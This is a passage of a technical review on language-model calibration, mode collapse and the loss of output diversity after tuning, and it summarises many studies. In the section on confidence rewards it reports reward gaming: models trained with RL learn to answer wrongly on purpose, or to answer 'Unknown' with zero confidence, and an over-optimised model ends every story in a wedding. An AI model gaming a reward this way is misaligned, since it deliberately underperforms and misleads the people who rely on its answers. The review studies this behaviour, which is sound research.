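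Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been in a particular place at a particular time could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the best results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a model with that accuracy that always claimed certainty would score 0.173.

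Other tests of recent models show both overconfidence and underconfidence:

- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in the "buried" one.
- *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested models on naming the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated 14.9% on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time and stated 43%.
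- *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer proprietary models' verdicts agreed better with their stated confidence than older models' verdicts did. This is a finding about consistency, and a model can be consistently overconfident.

A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of resolving each. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it resolved 9, or 10%, although its average forecast was 62%. A resolved conjecture had a higher forecast than an unresolved one about 71% of the time. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

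The study's design explains part of the gap. The researchers asked for 100 problems that the model had at least a 50% chance of resolving, which ruled out lower forecasts. The ranking is based on only nine successes, some of which used closely related proofs. Temperature scaling could not correct these forecasts, because dividing the log odds never moves a probability from above 50% to below it. Subtracting about 2.6 from all the log odds would lower a 62% forecast to about 10% and keep the conjectures in the same order. Finding the right amount to subtract requires a record of past successes and failures.

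### Counting agreement among answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree in meaning as the confidence estimate. On its own, this share supports only the frequency and policy readings, but it was the best calibrated of the measures Müller and colleagues compared.

If the true share is 60%, reducing the standard error from about 15 percentage points to 5 takes about 96 answers instead of 10. More answers may not improve calibration much, though. Tian and colleagues tried 20 instead of 10 with ChatGPT and saw no meaningful gain, which suggests that most of the error came from mistakes the model repeated. The high error on TruthfulQA fits this explanation, since a model that has learned a common misconception may give it every time.

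Temperature scaling can also partly correct agreement shares. It reduced GPT-4's error on TruthfulQA from 0.445 to 0.334. Unanimous results may partly explain why the correction is limited, because ten identical answers out of ten have infinite log odds, which no finite temperature can lower.

### Further training on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning changes the model's weights. They took four open models already trained with RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with log loss on the letter of the right answer. Because log loss is strictly proper, this pulls the probability of each letter toward the chance that it is right. The model is again forecasting text, but the text is now an answer key, so the forecast and belief readings coincide, as they did for the truthful reporter of a coin toss.

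The table compares this method with a single temperature fitted to held-out questions. "Same tests" means new questions from the three tests used in training, and ARC is a separate science test.

| Model | Same tests: uncorrected | One temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC: uncorrected | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
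| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning gave the lower error for all four models on the familiar tests and raised accuracy slightly. On ARC it was much better for two models and no better for the other two. These figures cover only the chosen letter. Xiao and colleagues also measured calibration over all four letters on the familiar tests, and there the single temperature did better for every model. A user who also needs probabilities for the rejected options may therefore gain little from fine-tuning.

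A second version also trains the model to predict the words of the questions. For the Tulu model, this raised accuracy on the familiar tests from 62% to 83%, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC. The extra training also made calibration harder to preserve, so this version adds a term that sorts the training questions by confidence, measures the share of right answers in each group, and pulls the confidence toward that share. With this term, the ECE was 0.090. Training on the term alone brought the ECE near zero, but the model was then close to random guessing, with an accuracy of 25%.

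Xiao and colleagues attribute the trade-off to an accuracy threshold above which a given kind of model cannot be perfectly calibrated. For confidence in the chosen answer, such a limit can only come from how the model learns, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy always yields an ECE of zero.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers pays for a lucky guess as much as for knowledge. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model reason, answer and then state a confidence $q$. They subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

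$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. That maximum is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's probability of being right as its confidence.

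In the earlier illustration, A was right for 60% of the questions and B for 40%. Answering A with a stated confidence of 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 99% scores 0.21. Answering B with a calibrated confidence of 40% scores 0.16. The best policy is therefore to answer A and state 60% every time. Both the answer and the written number would have token probabilities close to 1, and the model's uncertainty would appear only in the value of the written number.

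The reward needs both parts. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The log score causes trouble even when a right answer earns an extra point. An honest answer then has an expected reward of

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. For answer A it is −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence close to zero, which earns almost exactly 0, pays better.

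*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with several rewards. When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell almost to zero, and some runs ended with a model that answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA, a reading test, with some of the source passages removed.

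| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double-weighted Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Under the last two rewards, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrongly when it is unlikely to be right, and the relative loss of accuracy was greatest on hard questions. The double-weighted Brier reward barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but brought it close to zero on another.

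Damani and colleagues tested their own confidence reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on a similar version of HotpotQA. The model reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37 when trained on correctness alone. On six other tests, the average ECE was 0.21 with the confidence reward, 0.46 with correctness alone and 0.40 for the base model. The confidence reward therefore improved calibration on new kinds of question too, but the model was much less well calibrated on them than on HotpotQA.

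Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty accounted for only a small part of the gain. This prompt reduced the correctness-trained model's error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the confidence reward had an error of only 0.09 without the analysis. Damani and colleagues also weighted votes among repeated answers by the model's stated confidence, which produced more accurate final answers than a plain majority vote.

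The correctness-trained model's token probabilities also kept some useful information. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the confidence-trained model's stated numbers did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69. Its ECE was 0.36, so the probabilities needed rescaling, but they still ranked the answers usefully. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance, so even rescaled probabilities would have done little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

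Later work extends the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) aims at distributions over several answers.

### Whether stated confidence is only a way of speaking

Stated confidence is a trained output, so a model that writes "90%" may only have learned that confident prose contains such numbers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence depends both on whether a model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. These concerns are greater when a model is trained with a confidence reward, because the reward acts directly on the written number.

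The usual reply is that anyone can check calibration, whatever produces the number, because the standard measures need only a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer was right. If answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, a clinic can use the figure to decide which cases go to a doctor, even if the model has only learned to write lower numbers for obscure subjects. A tuned model's token probabilities are also trained outputs, so the objection is no reason to trust them more than the written numbers.

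This reply justifies using the number, but it doesn't show that the model has a belief of that strength. It also holds only for questions and prompts like those in the check. A model that writes "90%" after every answer is calibrated only on tests where it happens to be right 90% of the time. Good ranking is harder to explain as a fixed habit, but it could still come from signs of difficulty that any reader would notice. To test this, the model could forecast another model's success on the same questions. If it did this as well as it forecasts its own success, its stated confidence would probably reflect the questions more than its own knowledge.

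### What outsiders can still measure

Which methods are open to an outsider depends on what the developer provides.

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Single temperature | Token probabilities and questions with known answers |
| Adaptive temperature | The model's internal states, so usually open weights |
| Stated confidence | Text only |
| Agreement | Text only, but many runs |
| Fine-tuning or confidence rewards | Weights that the user can train |

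Commercial access to token probabilities has been unstable. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced official support for log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them had stopped working on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, with an error message that the model did not support log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, reported getting none from either model in the title, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Google's newer Interactions API also lacks the log-probability settings, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

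OpenAI's models give only partial access to log-probabilities. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the company's reasoning models have lacked them since the first, o1-preview. Some later models return them when the user turns reasoning off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in that mode, but receiving an empty list after requiring the reply to follow a fixed data format. A test in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* succeeded with GPT-5.4 and failed with GPT-5.4-mini. These are users' reports, not official documentation, and access may change again.

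An outsider can fit a temperature to some commercial models' log-probabilities, but the result applies only to answers given without reasoning. For answers that follow a chain of reasoning, the model's stated confidence and the agreement among repeated samples are usually the only options. A user with enough questions whose answers are known can measure and correct the errors in both.

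## Near-identical answers: what was observed and how it was disputed

The corrections in the last section rely on questions with known answers, but the dispute over near-identical output mostly concerns prompts with many acceptable answers. It began when janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" several times at a temperature of 1. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the replies were very similar, and all said that there is no one answer to this question. The model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. OpenAI's untuned davinci model continued the same prompt in many different ways.

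Similar questions, such as "Are AIs real?", produced almost the same reply. janus first suspected that the tuning data contained many tactful answers to controversial questions and that the model applied the pattern too widely. A test with fiction suggested that this explanation was insufficient. janus gave the model the start of a "greentext", a story in the clipped style of the message board 4chan, narrated by a lawyer whose client is a Google chatbot. The narrator kept leaving just as the story began to develop, even when janus restarted it from a slightly later point. Since such stories were probably rare in the tuning data, janus concluded that the narrowing also affects kinds of text that tuning did not cover.

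### The number tests

janus also asked both models for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The untuned model's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. On other prompts the tuned model's top number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. If one number has a probability of 70% and the other hundred share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.9 bits, compared with 6.7 bits when all 101 are equally likely.

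In the fair-die version of the test, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number, so human bias in picking numbers can't be the whole explanation.

Small changes in wording usually left the top number unchanged, but an entirely different prompt often changed it. When janus formatted the prompt as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly flat distribution, flatter than davinci's. The distribution was much less flat when the same code appeared inside a chat. The tuned model could still spread its probability widely, but it seldom did so in the question-and-answer format that resembled its tuning data.

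### Higher temperatures and edited answers

Raising the temperature did not bring back the variety. At 1.4, the answers to a question like the one about bugs hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because a token with a probability of 0.99 and only one alternative would still have a probability of 0.96 at that temperature. At 1.9, the answers soon became incoherent, but they followed the usual template until the first nonsensical token. This is more informative, because the text went from repetitive to incoherent without passing through a range of sensible alternatives.

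janus considered removing the most likely tokens and rescaling the rest, but this fails wherever only one token makes sense, as in the second half of a long word. A program would need to know which near-certain tokens were justified.

In another experiment, janus changed part of an answer and let the model continue at temperature 0, always taking the top token. The original answer ended by leaving it to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus changed one word in the first sentence, and the model continued sensibly from the new word before reaching almost the same ending. Next, janus inserted a claim that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, and the last sentence was identical to the original. One of the later edits changed the conclusion, and the model wrote that bugs are probably real, again with high confidence.

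janus called these endings attractors, a term from the study of dynamical systems for states that a system returns to after a disturbance. janus found none in the base model, even at low temperatures. Attractors seem to fit janus's comparison of the tuned model to a goal-directed agent, but the edited answers were still answers to the same question. If most tactful replies to such a question end by leaving the matter to the reader, an accurate forecaster of tactful replies would also return to that ending.

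Some prompts avoided near-identical answers. People had noticed that GPT-3 described the shapes of letters with the same few phrases about rectangles and lines. janus got fairly accurate descriptions from text-davinci-002 by including examples in the prompt that each described a letter differently. The model had therefore retained some information about letter shapes that was missing from its usual answers.

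### The correction and the wedding parties

In a later correction, janus acknowledged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had described its method only as "similar but slightly different", using the same human feedback data. It later emerged that the company had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The correction changes the likely cause of the narrowing but not the observations. It does not rule out a role for human ratings, because imitating selected samples can sharpen probabilities much as a reward does.

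There was separate evidence that reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, told janus about an accident there. Researchers had trained a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended in a wedding party. Usually the plot led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This is a second-hand anecdote about a model that OpenAI never released. OpenAI did publish samples from an over-optimised summariser, whose summaries followed one template and repeated the same spelling mistakes.

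The reward may explain why the weddings appeared after every prompt, while text-davinci-002 gave different stock answers to different questions. If weddings get the highest sentiment score, then a wedding is the best ending for any story. Human raters judge whether an answer suits the request, so the answer they prefer depends on the question.

### The attempt to reproduce the results

Conmy and Millidge (2023), in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated janus's first number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The strong preference for 97 did not appear. They then compared the models on four prompts, two from janus and two that imitated a Python session and a command line. They found no clear pattern of higher entropy in the base model.

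They also reported a prompt on which the base model had the lowest entropy, but later called this result weaker than they had hoped because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number in the range. Readers also pointed out that the tuned models came from code-davinci-002, not davinci. This problem affects janus's comparison too, although janus noted that the two untuned models usually gave similar number predictions.

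Conmy and Millidge found that davinci, the untuned model, could also write that the lawyer leaves. Somebody left in six of their first ten continuations, and the text fell into a loop in three. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which multiplies all the log odds by 3.3 and so alone makes the output less varied. The test shows that leaving was a likely continuation for davinci, but not that davinci was as repetitive as text-davinci-002 at the same temperature.

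They attributed the difference between the tuned models to the KL penalty. RLHF usually includes this penalty, which limits how far the entropy can move from the starting model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. The explanation is reasonable, but it depends on a strong enough penalty, and they acknowledged that over-optimised models do have lower entropy. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a preference for 97 was not a general effect of RLHF.

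### What token entropy can miss

One commenter on the reply objected that text-davinci-003 produced a strikingly narrow range of output in practice, whatever the graphs showed. The commenter had spent hours asking it for Japanese verse and got nothing usable, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily. The commenter argued that a model can have many options at each token and still always reach the same outcome, like a chess grandmaster with several good moves that all beat a weaker opponent.

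The mathematics supports this. The entropy of a whole text $Y$ is the sum of the average token entropies along the way. If $f(Y)$ is some feature of the text, such as how the story ends, the total also splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(f(Y)) + H(Y \mid f(Y))$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the ending, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the ending is known. Suppose one model chooses evenly among 16 endings and can write each in 16 ways. Another always ends with a wedding but can write the story in 256 ways. Both models have 256 equally likely stories and an entropy of 8 bits, so their average token entropy is the same if the stories are equally long. But two stories from the second model always share an ending, compared with 6% of pairs from the first.

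The problem hardly arises for a random number, because a single token contains almost the whole answer. The number tests were therefore a fair use of token entropy, but they could not settle whether RLHF makes stories or poems more alike. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent meaning. The reply's author had already tried this and given up, because the embeddings of similar texts were far apart. Later studies rely heavily on embeddings, which have problems of their own.

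*Generative AI mode collapse*, a short essay without measurements, argues that developers tolerate the loss of variety because tuning improves the default answer, while the sameness is visible only across many outputs.

### Whether tuning only scales up the raw scores

janus reported that people often asked whether all this was just a lower effective temperature. On this view, tuning mostly multiplies the raw scores by some factor, so that the model takes the top token more often. There is a good reason for training to do this, since the most likely continuation is often the safest answer. It would also explain the narrowing on unfamiliar prompts such as the greentext, because larger scores would sharpen every kind of text.

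The view can be tested in its exact form. If tuning multiplied every score by 3, sampling at a temperature of 3 would restore the base model's probabilities. Raising a token from 60% to 99% against a single rival requires multiplying the scores by about 11. After that much scaling, text sampled at a temperature of 1.9 should still be more repetitive than the base model's normal output, but janus got word salad. Scaling also cannot change the order of the options, yet text-davinci-002's order of preferred numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, which suggests a more complicated change.

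A ranking test gives clearer evidence. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 base models and their chat versions predict the last word of story passages, then counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. After tuning, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Pure scaling would have left these counts unchanged, so tuning changed the order of the tokens as well as the sharpness of the distribution.

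Scaling can still account for much of the effect in some settings. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's confidence on multiple-choice questions by applying a single temperature. In open text, dividing the scores by that temperature would also raise the probability of thousands of unsuitable tokens, a problem that does not arise with four listed options.

### Weaker prediction and repeated passages

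Li and colleagues then measured how much tuning had reduced models' ability to predict text. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with tuned versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, new BBC stories and chat data. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to an even choice among ten tokens. The tuned models did consistently worse, even on chat data like their tuning data.

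Li and colleagues next trained both the base and the tuned models further on text from each collection. The tuned models still predicted less well than the base models, so tuning had not just suppressed prediction in a way that a little more training could reverse. The researchers claim only that recovering it is not trivial, and longer training might have closed the gap.

The tuned models were most certain about their own writing, where their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. The tuned models gave a non-negligible probability (above one in a hundred million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did on human text, but to far fewer on their own text. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not have these opposite effects.

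To compare whole answers, Li and colleagues sampled 100 continuations for each of 80 prompts. They used a stricter top-p setting for the base models (0.7) than for the RLHF models (0.9), so that both produced a similar proportion of distinct short phrases. Even so, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF answers on average. About a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 words, about the length of a sentence.

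The researchers then aligned the 100 answers with software biologists use to compare proteins. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same position in at least a fifth of the answers. The RLHF answers contained several such spans in the same order, with more varied wording between them, while the base model's answers to the same prompts had no such structure. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and the end. This is a more systematic version of janus's observation about endings, though Li and colleagues did not edit the answers to see whether the model would return to the original wording.

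### Whether acting requires predictability

Li and colleagues argue that this narrowing is more than a side effect of RLHF. A system that writes a long answer toward a goal has to rely on what it will write later, so it should avoid text that makes its own next steps hard to predict. They call the anchor spans an implicit blueprint. A forecaster, by contrast, should keep all the uncertainty that real documents have. They conclude that a model of fixed size must make some trade-off between predicting and acting.

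The convincing part is that keeping improbable tokens out makes long answers more reliable. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing an answer, a 1,000-token answer will go wrong 63% of the time. Li and colleagues add that base models are sensitive to even one incoherent token, since it serves as evidence about the kind of document they are continuing.

But the argument supports predictability within one answer, while the anchor spans show similarity between answers. If $f(Y)$ is now the plan of an answer, the formula above separates uncertainty about the plan from uncertainty about the text given the plan. Reliable writing requires only the second to be small. A model could choose at random among ten equally good outlines and then follow its choice almost deterministically, and its answers would still differ from run to run.

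Their formal argument also allows for this. It shows that an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one whose next state is drawn by chance, because an average can't exceed a maximum. But the average equals the maximum when all the options are equally good, so the agent then loses nothing by choosing at random. Anchor spans across separate runs therefore need a further explanation, such as narrow training data or small differences in reward that training has exaggerated.

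Li and colleagues found signs that tuned models carry more information about upcoming tokens. They trained a simple linear predictor on the internal state of Llama 2 7B to guess tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. It did better on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's. However, the base model's internal states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's states predicted the base model's text, so at least part of the advantage came from the RLHF model's text being easier to predict. A model can also encode the next few words of a familiar template without comparing where different plans would lead.

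The loss of predictive skill may also have a simpler cause. Most tuning no longer rewards accurate prediction of ordinary documents, so the skill can decline even if predicting does not conflict with acting. Ouyang and colleagues had put some pre-training text back into RLHF for a related reason. The ranking test gives mixed evidence on whether larger models lose less of the skill. Tuning reduced the share of last words predicted exactly by 12 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by only 1 in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the average number of wrong guesses rose by about the same amount in both.

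### Where newer models lose variety

Later studies can separate the stages of training, which outsiders could not do with OpenAI's models in 2022. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, using three versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. The Think version writes out its reasoning, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. The table gives the changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

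| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

These figures support Conmy and Millidge's doubt that reinforcement learning is the main cause. Supervised tuning reduced variety the most, especially in Think, which was trained on the reasoning of only two other models. But DPO also removed a good deal of variety from Instruct, and the order of training matters because later stages have less variety left to remove.

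RL-Zero also bears on the argument about acting, because it kept nearly all its variety even though reinforcement learning rewarded it for its results. It was much less reliable than Think, solving 50% to 61% of school arithmetic problems correctly, compared with Think's 93%. That fits a weaker version of Li and colleagues' claim, that reliability and sameness tend to increase together. However, variety helps a system that can try more than once. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised the base model's arithmetic accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's attempts were nearly all alike.

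Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from the models writing fewer wrong programs. The share remaining was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions with checkable constraints. Removing mistakes could not explain the loss on story prompts, although a language model acting as judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

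The wording of the stories became more varied while their meanings converged. Think's stories scored 0.80 for lexical variety, up from the base model's 0.23, but the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This differs from the verbatim repetition that Li and colleagues found in Llama 2. Counting distinct phrases therefore can't replace measuring the variety of ideas.

### Base models that repeat themselves

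Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that tuning mostly reveals preferences a base model already has. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, none about the topics they later tested. The tuned model still settled on particular images for most of those topics. When they added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and most often called time a river, in 48% of its answers. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only when they included five to seven copies of it.

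They also got repetitive answers from the untuned base model. After a plain introduction, its metaphors for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm, but when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same prompt, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. The contrast janus drew between varied base models and repetitive tuned ones therefore depends on the prompt. A model with no preference training can give near-identical answers if the prompt makes an assistant the likely writer.

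This evidence covers one task and five topics. The base models may also have seen assistant-like text in pre-training, as Olmo 3's developers intended, so the preferences may not come from ordinary human writing. Fortier and colleagues found that the frequency of phrases in the pre-training text did not by itself predict which images the models would favor. Still, some of the narrowing begins before tuning. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data? (2026)* compared continuations by OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo with the real continuations in their training text. The models' versions were less varied under every sampling method tested, so even a base model's output understates the range of what people write.

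### Similarity scores for current models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known recent study of repetition, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers' embeddings using a score that is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

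Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens more strictly when the model is more certain. This avoids incoherent text, but 61% of the answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Raising the temperature therefore remains a poor way to get more varied answers, as janus found.

These scores are easy to overinterpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues gave 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind? (2026)* estimated a fairer baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore compatible with quite different ideas, but scores above 0.8 within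 one model are still evidence of repetition.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of shared meaning, while a method that matched individual sentences correlated at 0.61. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with their ratings of similarity in form.

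Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures to compare open models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from a single model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. The repetition within one model that janus described has therefore increased in these families, but there is weaker evidence that all models are becoming the same. Model sizes and designs also changed over the period, and the study left out the largest commercial systems, so the trend may not hold for them.

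Stock openings and endings also persist, though each model tends to have its own. Endings differed on average by 0.10 between two answers from the same model and by 0.30 between answers from two different models, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference between models' endings had more than doubled since 2024.

Changing the request still helps more reliably than raising the temperature. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching (2026)*, asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for diverse teaching material reduced the overlap in wording by 34% and embedding similarity by 28%. Some of that gain was superficial, because the models used a wider vocabulary but hardly changed their mix of teaching methods. Open questions still made up less than 5% of their comments on essays.

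## Whether models can sample from a distribution on request

When a user asks a model to return A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the request specifies the correct distribution. Repeated calls should return A about 70% of the time, which gives a target for measuring the model's error. Variety in stories or metaphors is harder to assess because there is no clear correct amount.

### Three abilities and one measure

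A model could respond to such a request in three ways:

- It could describe the distribution, for instance by writing "A 70%, B 30%" in one reply.
- It could assign the right probabilities to its tokens, so that A has a probability of 0.7 where the answer begins.
- It could produce matching outcomes over many independent calls, each of which starts without any record of the others.

If the model answers with a single token and no text before it, its outcomes at T = 1 will follow its token probabilities. If it reasons first, the final token's probability again doesn't indicate how often the model chooses A.

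The usual measure of the error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

If the target is 0.7 and 0.3 but the model always answers A, both differences are 0.3, so the distance is 0.30. A distance of 0 means the distributions match, and 1 means they have no outcome in common. The worst score a repetitive model is likely to get depends on the target. If the target gives equal probability to each whole number from 1 to 5, always answering with the same number produces a distance of 0.80. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.06 on that target after 200 calls because of chance.

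### Base and tuned models on the same targets

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares three base models with their tuned versions, using 200 calls for each target at T = 1. The table shows the distances for two pairs, alongside the score of a model that always gives the most likely answer.

| Target | Always the likeliest answer | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, tuned |
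|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, all equal | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 5, peaks at 1 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 1 to 5, half on the first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The largest change was in the third pair, Qwen2.5 7B. Its tuned version matched the "always the likeliest answer" column on every target, while the base model averaged 0.20.

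The base models sampled better than the tuned models but were still unreliable. Jang and colleagues count a distance above 0.20 as a failure, and all three base models failed on both of the uneven five-way targets. The tuned Llama model did better than its base on the 70/30 target, with a nearly perfect distance of 0.02. That may be a coincidence, because the same model gave one side of a fair coin about 91% of the time.

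One weakness of the comparison is that the base models' prompts included three worked examples before each question, while the tuned models' prompts included none. The base models needed the examples because they don't reliably follow bare instructions. Jang and colleagues addressed this with a further experiment that used one prompt throughout and changed only the weights. They took the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's, then added different fractions of it to the base. For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125%. The rise from none to all is about three quarters of the gap in the original comparison, so the prompts explain at most a minor part of that gap.

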